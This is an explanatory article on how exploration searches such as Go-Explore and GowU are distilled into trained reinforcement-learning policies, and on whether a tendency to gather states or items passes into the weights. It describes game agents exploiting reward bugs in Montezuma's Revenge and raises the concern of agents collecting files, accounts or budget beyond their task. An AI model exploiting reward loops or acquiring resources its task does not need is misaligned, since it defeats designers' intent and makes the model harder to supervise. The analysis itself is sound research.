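# Distilling the Results of Exploration into Trained Agent Policies

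## Search outside the network and what it can pass on

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In some environments, reward is so rare that the agent hardly ever finds any this way. Researchers sometimes handle these by having a search program explore first and record what it finds, then training a neural network on the record. People then use the trained network. Training a network on the output of another process, in this case a search, is called distillation.

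At each time step the environment is in a state, such as a position in a maze. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to another state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a trajectory as the sequence of information drawn from a history of such steps, in practice the states, actions and rewards of one attempt. A policy maps what the agent observes to what it does. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a trained network, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine these probabilities.

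Exploration means trying actions whose reward is unknown. An agent that always takes the best action it knows may miss a better one, but if it never stops exploring, it collects little reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, covers several ways to balance exploring with using what the agent already knows. The agent can act at random some of the time, or the designer can add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward that is large when the agent has rarely tried an action in a given state.

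The simplest way to distil a trajectory is behaviour cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning (training a policy from demonstrations). Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, write its loss as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

where the average runs over the demonstrator's states and actions. The loss falls as the network gives more probability to the action the demonstrator took. The formula has no term for how the demonstrator arrived at that action, and a good deal follows from the omission.

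### Where the exploring happens

Go-Explore, which a team at Uber AI Labs announced in 2018, is a very clear example of exploration outside the network. Its outer loop (the program that selects where to explore, what to keep and what to train on) keeps an archive of distinct states with a way to reach each, returns to one of them and takes random actions from there. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, used no neural network in this phase. For each archived state, the program stored a fixed list of actions leading there from the start. They note that such a list is not a proper policy, since it doesn't specify what to do in states it doesn't pass through. After exploration, they used imitation learning to train a network on the best trajectories, which produced a policy. Any preference for unfamiliar places was in ordinary code, in the rule for picking the next state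 to explore from.

The other arrangement adds a novelty bonus to the policy's own reward. Training then raises the probability of whatever earned the bonus, so the incentive to explore directly changes the policy's weights. *ExTra* (2026) gives language models extra reward for correct answers that differ from earlier ones. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) keeps the bonus but applies it only to a separate explorer model that is not deployed.

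An agent trained extensively with a novelty bonus may still show little tendency to seek new places, because it gets almost no bonus for states it has visited many times. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) describes an agent that starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, moves by chance into the east one and uses up the bonus there. By then it has forgotten how to return to where it left off in the west maze, and it no longer earns a bonus along the way back.

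Some systems fall between the two arrangements. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a variant of Go-Explore that trained a network during exploration to travel to whichever archived location the program selected. On two Atari games, exploring with this network found over four times as many new locations as taking random actions did. So the network had learned skills useful for exploration, such as getting past a particular obstacle. The program still selected the destination, which was either a location next to the agent or a random one from the archive.

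### Result, procedure and tendency

"The network learned from the search" can mean at least three things. The network may have learned the search result, which is the route or solution the search found. It may have learned the search procedure, which is how the search used its history to choose what to try next. Or it may have picked up an acquisitive tendency, meaning it tends to gather new states, items or skills where the task does not reward doing so.

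A procedure for exploring and a tendency to explore look alike until the agent knows the way to the goal. A network with only the procedure would explore an unknown maze methodically and head for the goal from then on, while a network with the tendency would keep visiting side corridors even after it had learned the route.

A search's result can pass into the network without the procedure that found it, because many different searches end in the same route. If a random walk and a systematic sweep produce the same list of states and actions, training on that list has the same effect whichever search produced it, so nothing specific to either search can reach the weights.

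A second reason is that many trained policies receive only the current observation. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a learning algorithm as a function from a long history of observations, actions and rewards to a choice of action. Unless the observation marks which corridors have been tried, a policy without that history gets the same input on its first and fifth visits to a junction, and so gives the same action probabilities both times. It cannot follow the rule "take the corridor not yet tried", whatever data it trained on.

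The second reason protects less against the tendency than against the procedure. A network that sees only the current screen lacks the memory needed to seek out unvisited places, but it can easily represent a habit of picking up items, since walking towards every coin in view requires no memory.

### One maze, three sets of training data

In a hypothetical maze with reward only at the goal, a search takes 2,000 steps, visits 90 different cells and finds a 24-step route. Counting the starting cell among the 90, only 89 steps, about 4.5%, entered a new cell, and the rest were spent in cells the search had already visited.

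Suppose first that the network trains only on the route. It gets 24 examples, 1.2% of the log, which leave out 65 of the 90 visited cells. In this maze, the cloned policy walks to the goal in 24 steps if nothing disturbs it. If it is pushed off the route, it does whatever the network happens to output there. Nothing in the data teaches it to seek out new cells.

The policy also gains little skill at finding routes in mazes it hasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues trained policies to imitate shortest paths from up to 40 mazes, then tested them on 10 unseen layouts. In the larger mazes, 32 cells by 32, plain behaviour cloning had a 0% success rate on the unseen layouts, though it nearly always reached the goal in the training mazes.

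Suppose the network trains on every successful attempt. Five attempts reached the goal, in 24, 30, 38, 46 and 62 steps, which makes 200 steps in all. Together they cover more cells than the best attempt alone, so the policy copes better when something knocks it off the best route. They also contain detours. At one junction, four attempts went east, while the fifth went north into a dead end, came back and then went east. The data therefore contain five turns east and one north. A cloned policy that sees only its position minimizes its loss by matching those frequencies, so it turns north one time in six. It is just as likely to do so straight after leaving the dead end, so these turns are not sensible exploration.

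Successful attempts are also where an acquisitive tendency could slip in without any procedure. Scatter worthless coins through the maze, and let the search program count "same cell, one more coin" as a new state. The program will then favour trajectories that pick up coins, some of those will reach the goal, and a network that clones them may learn to pick up coins as well. The set-up is not far-fetched. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, one version of Go-Explore in *First return, then explore* counted the keys an agent held as part of its location and gave extra weight, when choosing where to explore from, to the entry with the most keys. (Keys are useful in that game, so collecting them there is ordinary good play.)

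How many of a trajectory's unnecessary actions the trained policy keeps depends on the training method. Behaviour cloning copies them along with the useful ones. A method that uses the trajectory as a guide and then optimises the score is more likely to drop them, and Ecoffet and colleagues saw needless detours disappear in Go-Explore's second phase.

A network with memory can be trained on the full log, in order, to predict each action from the steps before it. Regularities such as "after a dead end, go back to the nearest untried corridor" help it to do this. The network could memorise the log of a single maze, so training would probably need logs from many mazes, which have the search procedure in common.

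Laskin and colleagues ran a similar experiment, with a reinforcement learning algorithm in place of the search. They saved the algorithm's learning histories on many tasks, including dark rooms where an agent must find an invisible goal, and trained a network to predict each action from the history before it. With its weights frozen, the network then explored new rooms, found the goal and returned to it in later episodes. The same kind of network, trained only on expert trajectories, failed to explore in most settings. Near-optimal learning appeared only when the network's input covered two to four episodes. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) still describes the method's aim as getting a model to internalise how the source algorithm improves over its lifetime.

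*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) examines what a network learns from full search records, using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers ran a depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before backing up, on 500,000 puzzles. They trained one small network on the whole record of each search, including dead ends, and another on only the 285,000 records of solved puzzles, pruned to the steps that reached the target. The network trained on full records tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the search had, and for a given number of mistakes it solved much the same set. The network trained on pruned records solved a rather different set, mostly within ten attempts. The mistake counts are not quite comparable, because a mistake is a wrong end point inside one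 long answer for the first network and a separate sampled answer for the second.

It is less settled whether pruned or full search records train the better solver. Qin and colleagues found that pruned records worked better on Countdown and full ones on Sudoku. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) had earlier reported that training on full records beat training on optimal solutions on Countdown. The disagreement is probably because Qin and colleagues gave the network trained on pruned records many parallel attempts to equalise compute. The Countdown evidence is clearer on what passes into the weights. Networks trained on full records learned the search's own method, including its flaws.

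A network that has learned a search procedure does not necessarily have a tendency to explore. Yang and colleagues also trained networks to predict, snapshot by snapshot, how a breadth-first search spreads through a maze, and only then to output a move. These networks reached 100% success on unseen mazes. The search spread only in the predicted snapshots, while the agent itself simply walked towards the goal.

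What the network learns may depend heavily on how the log ends. Laskin and colleagues ran the source algorithm until it settled on the best policy it could find, so the last part of each history shows an agent that has stopped exploring and collects its reward. Suppose instead that the maze search finds its 24-step route at step 1,400 and spends the remaining 600 steps filling in the map. A network trained to continue that log would likely learn to keep gathering information after the route is known.

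### What depends on the answer

If the outer loop produces the gathering behavior, an operator can stop it by not running the loop, but if the behavior is in the weights, it stays with the policy even after the search program is deleted. In a maze, unnecessary gathering wastes a few steps. An agent with access to files, accounts or a budget can do more damage by collecting things its task does not require, and it is harder to supervise.

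*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), which shares three authors with Go-Explore, discusses the wider problem in open-ended search, meaning search that keeps producing new things without a fixed target. It distinguishes between what the experimenter hopes for (the ideal objective), the pressure the algorithm applies (the explicit incentives), and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives). Evolution is its main example. The explicit incentive is survival and reproduction, but people act on hunger and sexual desire, proxies that no longer reliably serve reproduction when food is plentiful and contraception is available. In the maze, the explicit incentive is to reach new cells, and the worry is that the trained policy will pursue some proxy for that.

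The analogy with evolution fits some training schemes better than others. Evolution selects the organisms that have the desires. The original version of Go-Explore saves trajectories in its first phase and trains a network only afterward, so that phase has no equivalent of an organism to select. Evolution looks more like training a policy with a novelty bonus throughout.

Ecoffet and colleagues also do not treat every gap between search and agent as a fault. They argue that much of what people value came from humans outgrowing evolution's incentive, and that designers may sometimes want agents to do the same. A policy that plays well and ignores novelty has departed from its search's incentive in the way its designers would want. Ecoffet and colleagues say they offer "few confident recommendations" on how to bring about good departures and avoid bad ones, and they propose experiments in low-stakes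 systems.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) discusses the same tension and adds that constraints that suited a system early on may stop working as the system changes. This warning applies most directly when the loop keeps running after deployment. A policy with frozen weights, cut off from its search, does not keep changing this way, which is a practical argument for keeping the search outside the network.

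Developers, however, have a reason to prefer ordered logs as training data. The maze results suggest that a policy that has learned only the route can't solve the next maze, while one that has learned the search procedure can. Ordered logs also show the search's gathering in full.

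## Recording the search and selecting training data

Training can use only what the search recorded, and systems that search first and train afterwards rarely keep an ordered log of everything they tried. Go-Explore keeps one trajectory for each distinct situation it has reached. GowU, a tree search from 2026, keeps a branching record of saved game states and deletes branches as it goes. Researchers then pick a few trajectories from these records as demonstrations, the examples that guide the network's training. Both steps discard most of what the search did, but some patterns in its behavior remain in the demonstrations.

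### How Go-Explore fills its archive

An Atari game has far too many states for an archive to hold each one, so Go-Explore groups similar states into cells. It counts a state as new only if the archive has no entry for that state's cell. In the version without game-specific knowledge, Ecoffet and colleagues make a cell by converting the game frame to greyscale, shrinking it and reducing the number of grey levels. Frames that are identical afterwards share a cell.

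If the treatment keeps too much detail, nearly every frame becomes a new cell and the archive grows out of control. If it keeps too little, the whole game falls into one cell and the program has nothing left to find. Go-Explore therefore keeps adjusting the width, height and number of grey levels while it runs. For each candidate setting it sorts a sample of recent frames into $n$ cells and computes

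$$O = \frac{H_n}{\sqrt{\left|\frac{n}{T} - 1\right| + 1}}$$

Here $T$ is a target number of cells, and $H_n$ measures how evenly the frames spread over the cells (their entropy divided by $\log n$, so an even spread gives 1). With an even spread, a setting that produces $T$ cells scores 1, and one that produces $2T$ cells scores about 0.71. The formula does not depend on the game's goal, and what counts as new changes during the run.

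The search starts with an archive that holds only the beginning of the game. The program picks a cell to explore from, with a probability proportional to the weight

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C_{\text{seen}} + 1}}$$

where $C_{\text{seen}}$ is the number of times exploration has visited the cell. A cell with 3 visits has weight $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$, and a cell with 99 visits has weight $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so the program picks the first five times as often. The score does not appear in this weight.

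Next, the program instantly returns the agent to the chosen cell by loading a saved simulator state. From there, the agent takes 100 random actions, or fewer if the game ends. At each step it repeats its previous action with 95% probability, so it holds one action for about 20 steps on average and tends to travel away from the cell instead of moving back and forth near it.

Finally, the program updates the archive. It assigns every state the agent passed through to a cell and adds any new cells, each with the trajectory that led there. If a cell is already in the archive, the new trajectory replaces the old one when it scores higher or is shorter. The loop then repeats, handling 100 cells at a time. None of these steps uses a neural network.

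The replacement rule makes the archive a poor record of how the search went. Suppose the agent first reaches a ledge after wandering for 400 steps, and later reaches it with the same score in 150. The program replaces the first trajectory with the second. Attempts that find nothing only raise the visit counts. The archive contains good routes to many places but doesn't record the order in which the program tried things, so it can't provide the kind of learning history that Laskin and colleagues trained on.

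When the designers add knowledge of the game, they can build other preferences into the choice of cell. For Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues add a location term to the weight:

$$W_{\text{location}} = \frac{2-h}{10} + k$$

The number $h$ counts how many of the cell's two horizontal neighbours are already in the archive. The key bonus $k$ is 1 for the cell with the most keys at its location and 0 for the others. A cell with 99 visits and both neighbours known has a weight of 0.1 without the bonus and 1.1 with it, so holding the most keys makes the program eleven times as likely to explore from there. (A further factor cuts the weight to a tenth for each level that the cell lies below the highest level reached.) The key bonus gives the program a strong preference for states with more items. This preference exists only in the program, and the trajectories the researchers export determine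 whether the network learns any of it.

### Particles and winners in GowU

GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty), the method in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026), replaces the archive of cells with a population of particles, each a copy of the game in its own current state. On Atari, it runs four groups of 32 particles. In one round on Montezuma's Revenge, each particle repeats a randomly chosen action for 5 to 15 steps, with a one-in-five chance at each step of playing a random action instead. The particle stops early if it earns a reward, because the character might die before the program can save the gain.

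A particle counts as dead if it loses a life or, in the game Pitfall, if it loses points. Each surviving particle adds a node to a tree. The node holds a snapshot of the game state, the total reward so far and a pointer to its parent node.

The program then picks the living particle with the highest total reward as the winner. It breaks ties by choosing the particle whose state has the highest uncertainty, a measure of how unfamiliar the state is. Suppose particle A has 400 points and is in a very unfamiliar room, while B and C both have 500 and C's surroundings are less familiar than B's. C wins, because A has fewer points and uncertainty is only used to break ties. Dead particles restart as copies of C, and A and B continue from where they are. After 10 to 20 such rounds, the program moves the whole group to the winner's state. If every particle in a group dies in the same round, each goes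 back one to three nodes and tries again.

To measure uncertainty, GowU uses random network distillation, which has little to do with distilling a policy. One network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The second network's error is large for observations unlike those it has trained on, so the program treats a large error as a sign of novelty. Unlike Go-Explore, GowU therefore trains a network during the search, but it uses this network only to rate states, not to choose actions. The policy is trained later, using only the game's own rewards.

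The search depends on that rating. When Mhammedi and Cohan instead picked winners at random among the survivors, the search did not complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in any of eight runs. With the rating, it found trajectories worth 98,249 points on average within 400 million frames, against 24,758 for the exploration phase of Go-Explore without game knowledge. On Pitfall, the averages were 54,440 and 6,945. The conditions differed, however. GowU explored with sticky actions, meaning that the game sometimes repeats the last action whatever the agent chooses, while Go-Explore explored a deterministic game. Mhammedi and Cohan also switched off Pitfall's twenty-minute timer during the search, which favoured GowU.

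Mhammedi and Cohan also work through an example of why copying survivors is efficient. Imagine a tree with one long correct path, where every fork offers the next step of the path and a trap. Particles on the path survive each step, but in the traps only a third do. Let $x$ be the fraction of particles on the path. Half of these take the right branch, and the fraction of the whole population that survives is $x + (1-x)/3$. Once the program has refilled the population with copies of survivors, the expected fraction on the path is

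$$x' = \frac{x/2}{(1+2x)/3} = \frac{3x}{2(1+2x)}$$

Starting from 1, this gives 1/2, 3/8, 9/28 and so on, never falling below 1/4. A single walker guessing at 20 forks in a row would get through about once in a million attempts. The result depends on the traps being deadly, and Mhammedi and Cohan note that someone could construct a tree to defeat any fixed search strategy.

The same copying removes dead ends from the record. GowU deletes a node once no active particle occupies it and no later node points back to it, so a branch disappears from the tree once all its particles have died or moved to the winner. Go-Explore at least keeps a route to each dead end it has found.

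GowU's tree also stores no actions. A demonstration from it is a sequence of snapshots several steps apart. Behaviour cloning cannot use this sequence because its loss requires the action taken in each state, so the training method has to learn how to get from one snapshot to the next. The policy therefore cannot copy the particles' clumsy movement, which comes from holding one random action at a time. The snapshots do preserve the places the agent passes through and the items it holds at each one.

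### Taking the highest score

For each Atari run, Ecoffet and colleagues export one trajectory. They measure the run by the best score at the end of an episode, which the program tracks with an extra cell representing the end of the game. They don't use the best score anywhere in the archive, because in games with negative rewards, such as Skiing, a high score midway through may be followed by unavoidable losses. Mhammedi and Cohan take the node with the highest total reward and follow the pointers back to the start.

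A demonstration omits most of what the search covered. Given game-specific knowledge, Go-Explore discovered all 255 rooms of Pitfall, but a demonstration contains only the rooms on its own route. It also omits visit counts, so a reader cannot tell that the program returned to a room because it had rarely been there.

A detour can survive this selection if it loses no points. Mhammedi and Cohan say that their trajectories may contain redundancies and loops. Between rewards, many particles have the same total, so GowU uses uncertainty to choose which ones to copy. The surviving line of snapshots is then the one that kept reaching unfamiliar places, and it is likely to include detours to them. Part of a demonstration may therefore look like curiosity, even though the exported file contains no novelty score. This follows from the selection rule, but Mhammedi and Cohan did not measure how common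 such stretches are.

Before training on the Atari games, they divide each demonstration into at most ten segments, each ending at a step where the agent received a reward. This removes one part of the wandering, which is anything the search did after its last reward. Removing it is useful because a network trained on a log that ends in aimless mapping would probably learn to keep mapping.

Selecting the highest score also favours lucky particles. When 128 particles play a game with randomness, the leader is often one that got lucky on a risky jump, and its snapshot records that the jump succeeded but not how likely it was to fail. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that some lucky sequences may be impossible to repeat reliably even with the best possible play, though they did not find this a major obstacle in their experiments.

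The reward used to rank trajectories sometimes differs slightly from the task's reward. In GowU's tests with a simulated robot hand, the task gives a reward only on completion, for instance when the hand has moved a ball to its target. For the search, Mhammedi and Cohan add one point when the hand first touches the object, and they mark a particle as dead if the hand later loses contact. They drop the extra point before training the policy, but every demonstration still comes from a particle in which the hand kept contact after first touching the object. The data therefore contain no example of the hand dropping the ball and picking it up again.

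### Taking the shortest route

Preferring shorter trajectories removes many of the unnecessary steps that remain when trajectories are selected only for a high score. If two trajectories reach the same cell with the same score, but one includes a detour into a side corridor, Go-Explore keeps the shorter one. For language models, a filter that keeps the shortest correct answer works on the same principle.

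How much gathering this removes depends on what the program treats as the same place. In the hypothetical maze with worthless coins, one route might reach the goal in 24 steps while another picks up three coins and takes 30. If a cell records only position, both routes end in the same cell with the same reward, and the program discards the longer coin route. If a cell also records the coins collected, the routes end in different cells and the program never compares their lengths, so the coin route stays in the archive and a researcher may export it.

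Ecoffet and colleagues avoid most of this problem on Atari by exporting only the trajectory in the cell for the end of the game. All trajectories that reach the end compete for that cell, regardless of how many items the agent has collected. A trajectory that takes extra steps to fetch an item that earns nothing is at a disadvantage if the program has also found the route without it. But a trajectory that skips the keys in Montezuma's Revenge will usually score lower, because keys open doors.

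GowU has no comparable rule. When particles have equal reward, it copies the one in the least familiar state, however long that particle took to get there, so it can easily keep the longer of two routes with the same score.

Choosing short routes also removes useful training data. The discarded trajectory's detour into the side corridor was the only example of an agent walking into a dead end and getting out again. A policy trained to clone only direct routes gets no examples of recovery. The deleted steps were also the best evidence of how the agent searched.

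### One demonstration or several

A policy trained on a single trajectory depends on the chance events of one run. On Atari, Ecoffet and colleagues train on ten demonstrations, each from a separate exploration run. They reason that the policy can follow the best demonstration and still benefit from the data in the worse ones. Mhammedi and Cohan also use ten demonstrations from ten separate runs. For the robot tasks, each demonstration has a different arrangement of goals and objects, so the training data has some variety from the start.

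A run can also supply more than one trajectory. In a simulated task where a robot arm has to put an object on a shelf, Ecoffet and colleagues found that trajectories from the same run differed a great deal. In some, the arm threw the object onto the shelf, and in others it set the object down gently. They exported several trajectories from each run, which kept variety that would have been lost if they had exported only the best one.

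Training on several demonstrations helps filter out accidental behavior. If one run in ten circles a room twice, the other nine show that the circling is unnecessary. Several demonstrations help much less with behavior caused by the search rule, because all ten runs used the same rule. For instance, ten GowU trajectories may all pass through unfamiliar side rooms because of the tie-break, and the data would not distinguish these detours from moves the game requires.

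### Excluding exploits

Montezuma's Revenge has a well-known bug that every demonstration could end up exploiting. Mhammedi and Cohan describe how the agent can stay in a treasure room indefinitely by repeating a certain sequence of actions, collecting 1,000 points at a time instead of moving on to the next level.

Extra demonstrations would not solve this, because in any run that finds the bug, the trajectories that use it will tend to have the highest scores. The search is working as intended when it picks them, since it looks for high scores and the bug keeps adding points. A more thorough search is more likely to find the bug. When an agent sits in one room piling up treasure, the fault is in the reward, which gives points for every piece, rather than in an acquisitive tendency, even though the player sees a fairly literal case of gathering for its own sake.

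GowU encountered another bug, which Mhammedi and Cohan say nobody had documented before. Each level has a middle room with a torch and a rolling skull. If the agent jumps left from the right-hand rope and hits the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game removes the key and gives a reward, as if the agent had used it. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it and repeat this indefinitely. GowU is very vulnerable to such loops because it ranks particles by reward before anything else. A particle that keeps repeating the loop will eventually rank first, and the program will move the others to its position.

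Mhammedi and Cohan excluded the bug during the search. Whenever a particle earns a reward, their program compares a small patch of the screen with stored pictures of the middle room, then checks the last four frames for the burst of movement that the jump produces. If both checks succeed, it marks the particle as dead, and the particle restarts from the current winner's state. Removing the affected trajectories afterwards would have helped little, because the search would have stayed in the loop and found no later levels to export.

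Both exclusions remove only one known exploit. GowU's check detects one jump in one room, so it would miss any other loop that earns reward. Researchers had worked intensively on Montezuma's Revenge for years before this bug was found, so others probably remain undiscovered.

Mhammedi and Cohan instead address the treasure room when they evaluate the trained policy, discarding any attempt in which the agent earns 30 or more rewards of exactly 1,000 points in a row. This keeps the bug from inflating the reported scores by much, although a streak of 29, worth 29,000 points, would still count. Discarding attempts doesn't change the policy's weights, so a policy that has learned to stay in the treasure room will still do so when it is used without this filter.

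Several of GowU's highest-scoring trained policies are harder to classify. They walk back and forth between the first room and its neighbour until the first key reappears, instead of travelling to distant rooms for keys, and sometimes finish levels faster this way. Mhammedi and Cohan regard this as a feature of the game, because certain levels need the first room's key more than once. They don't say whether the demonstrations already contained the waiting or the policies discovered it in training. The middle-room loop relies on the same reappearing key, and in both cases the agent's score rises as it collects the key repeatedly. The researchers had to know which rewards the game's designers intended in order to exclude the loop and allow the waiting.

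## Robustification by training backward along a found trajectory

A trajectory from Go-Explore's archive is a fixed list of actions that worked once, in a game without randomness. If a skull rolls past a moment later than it did during the search, a character following the same list walks into it. Robustification, Go-Explore's second phase, trains a network that can earn a similar score when such details vary. Ecoffet and colleagues do this with the backward algorithm, and Mhammedi and Cohan use a modified version of it on GowU's trajectories. Salimans and Chen (2018) devised the algorithm in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, using a recording of a human player. The network starts practicing from points along the trajectory and learns from the game's score, without having to copy the trajectory's actions.

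### Starting near the end

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get down two ladders and a rope, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to reach a key. According to Salimans and Chen, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. The backward algorithm first places the agent one jump away from the key. Once the agent reaches it often enough, the algorithm starts the agent halfway up the last ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope, and eventually at the game's normal starting point.

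The full procedure runs like this:

1. The program takes a demonstration with a saved game state and a reward for each time step. It sets a reset point $\tau$ at the end.
2. Many copies of the game run in parallel. Each loads a saved state from a small range of steps just before $\tau$, and the current network plays on from there.
3. An attempt succeeds if it collects at least as much reward as the demonstration did from the same step onward.
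4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the network on everything the attempts produced, including the failures.
5. If at least 20% of the attempts succeeded, the program moves $\tau$ back a little. The cycle then repeats until $\tau$ reaches the beginning of the game.

Salimans and Chen's network has a memory, so before each attempt the program feeds it the few demonstration steps that led up to the starting point. The program leaves these steps out of the training data.

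Salimans and Chen checked their reasoning on a toy problem, a cliff path of $N$ states. In each state one action leads forward and the other leads off the cliff, and only the far end gives a reward. An agent that starts at the beginning and acts at random needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to reach the reward, which is about a million for $N = 20$. If it starts next to the reward and works back, it needs roughly $N$ steps for each of the $N$ states, or about 400. Their measurements showed the same exponential and quadratic growth. The speedup depends on having a demonstration, which requires finding the way across first.

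The learning algorithm in step 4 is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). While the agent plays, PPO also trains an estimate of how much reward is still to come from each state. If an action turns out better than this estimate, it has a positive advantage $A$, and if it turns out worse, $A$ is negative. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable. To stop one lucky batch of play from changing the policy too much, it maximises the average of

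$$\min\big(uA,\ \text{clip}(u,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $u$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function holds $u$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Mhammedi and Cohan set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. If an action had a probability of 0.50 and went well, PPO gains nothing in that batch by raising it above 0.55.

PPO also includes a small entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities spread out. Unlike a novelty bonus, it doesn't depend on whether the agent has seen a state before. Salimans and Chen had to tune it carefully, because a policy that acted too randomly made too many mistakes to match the demonstration over a whole game, while one that acted too predictably stopped trying alternatives and so stopped learning. They found no settings that worked on Gravitar or Pitfall.

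### When the starting point moves

GowU's version makes the test for success explicit. An attempt that starts at step $t_{\text{start}}$ of the demonstration succeeds if

$$R_{\text{agent}} \ge R_{\text{demo}}(t_{\text{start}}) - \delta$$

where $R_{\text{agent}}$ is the reward the agent collects, $R_{\text{demo}}(t_{\text{start}})$ is what the demonstration collects from that step to the end of the segment, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. Mhammedi and Cohan set the tolerance to 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and to 1,500 points on Pitfall, where the agent can lose points along the way.

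The program picks starting states at random from a 25-step window of the demonstration and tracks the success rate over the latest 32 or so attempts. If the rate is 0.2 or more, it moves the window back by a random distance of roughly 6 to 19 steps. If the rate is lower, it moves the window forward by 13 to 25 steps to give the agent an easier start. At the beginning of the demonstration, the required success rate rises to 0.95.

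A network that fails four times in five can therefore keep moving to earlier starting points, but it can't finish training at that success rate. An attempt that starts earlier still has to play through the later stretch, and this extra practice limits the harm from the low threshold. Each of the ten segments of an Atari demonstration goes through this process, and its window continues back past the segment's own start to the beginning of the game. Neither threshold depends on whether the agent took the demonstrated route.

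### Adding noise

Atari games are deterministic unless researchers add randomness. One method, sticky actions, repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 at every frame. A milder method makes the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of the game.

Salimans and Chen trained without sticky actions, and their policy scored 74,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge. When they tested it with sticky actions, its average fell to 10,000. Replacing 1% of its actions with random ones reduced the score to 8,400. Waiting at the start made little difference, so the policy, though fragile, hadn't simply memorised one sequence of button presses.

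Ecoffet and colleagues added both kinds of noise during training. The noise repeatedly pushes the agent off its route, so the network practises getting back.

### Why detours tend to disappear

In the hypothetical maze, suppose the demonstration shows an agent turning north at a junction, walking into a dead end, coming back and then going east to the goal. Training starts next to the goal and moves the starting point backward along this path. When the starting point reaches the second visit to the junction, the network learns to go east there. The starting point then moves through the dead end, and the network learns to walk out. Next it reaches the first visit to the junction. If the network's only input is the agent's position, that input is the same on both visits, so the network already goes east. The agent reaches the goal without entering the dead end, the attempt counts as a success,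 and the starting point moves further back. The trained policy therefore omits the detour, even though no step of the algorithm looks for detours.

If the dead end had held a key to a door in front of the goal, attempts that went east at once would have earned nothing and failed the success test. The reset point would then have stayed near the junction until the network had learned to fetch the key first. The success test therefore preserves the detours needed for the score.

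This account is too tidy for a real game, where enemies move between visits and a network with memory may be able to tell one visit from another. There the discount helps. PPO maximises a discounted return,

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

in which a reward $t$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value. With Mhammedi and Cohan's setting of $\gamma = 0.999$, a 400-step detour, about 27 seconds of play, multiplies the value of the next reward by $0.999^{400} \approx 0.67$. If heading straight for the reward is worth 1, going by the detour is worth 0.67. PPO will then shift probability towards the direct move, provided the agent sometimes tries it.

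The discount does much less to discourage small inefficiencies. A six-step trip into a side corridor reduces the value of the next reward by about 0.6%, a difference that chance variation in the game can easily hide. The discount also has no effect once no reward lies ahead, so an agent that has collected everything within reach can wander without lowering its return. Similarly, training barely penalises picking up worthless coins close to the route, though it doesn't reward this either.

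Time limits on attempts also give the agent some incentive to take shorter routes. In Go-Explore, the program ends an attempt if its score falls below what the demonstration had earned 50 steps earlier. If the demonstration scored 100 points by step 20, the agent must have 100 by step 70. This stops the agent from adding long detours of its own, but it doesn't remove the demonstration's detours, because the limit includes the time the demonstration spent on them. GowU ends an attempt that takes more than twice the average length of recent successful ones plus 500 steps on Atari, so its limit tightens as the agent finds shorter routes.

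All of this assumes that the network is trained only on the game's reward. *First return, then explore* uses a modified form of the algorithm, and any modification that adds an imitation loss would restore some of the pressure to copy the demonstration's detours.

### The contrast with novelty-trained agents

The detours that Ecoffet and colleagues saw disappear included trips into a dead end and back. They contrast this with policies trained on novelty bonuses, which often detour to explore dead ends. Such policies also jump a great deal, apparently because the bonus rewards reaching states that are only reachable in mid-air. Their examples are agents trained with Deep Curiosity Search and with random network distillation, which GowU uses to measure unfamiliarity in its search.

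This is the most direct evidence on the question from Atari, and it comes from watching videos. Ecoffet and colleagues don't support the contrast by counting how often either kind of policy visits dead ends per game. Their explanation is plausible, particularly for Deep Curiosity Search, which rewards exploration within a single life. Because that bonus resets with every life, it doesn't run out during training, so the policy has a lasting incentive to explore.

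The comparison is also weak because the policies differ in skill as well as in what they trained on. In the scores that Ecoffet and colleagues collected for Montezuma's Revenge, Deep Curiosity Search reached 3,500 points and random network distillation 11,347, compared with 43,763 for Go-Explore without game knowledge. An agent that doesn't know where the next reward is may enter a dead end because it hasn't learned anything better to do. A viewer of the video can't easily tell this from a trained preference for unfamiliar places.

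Ecoffet and colleagues suggest also giving novelty-trained agents a robustification phase that rewards only the game's score. That would make a better experiment than comparing separate systems. Researchers could count an agent's dead-end visits before and after further training without the novelty bonus.

### Go-Explore's results

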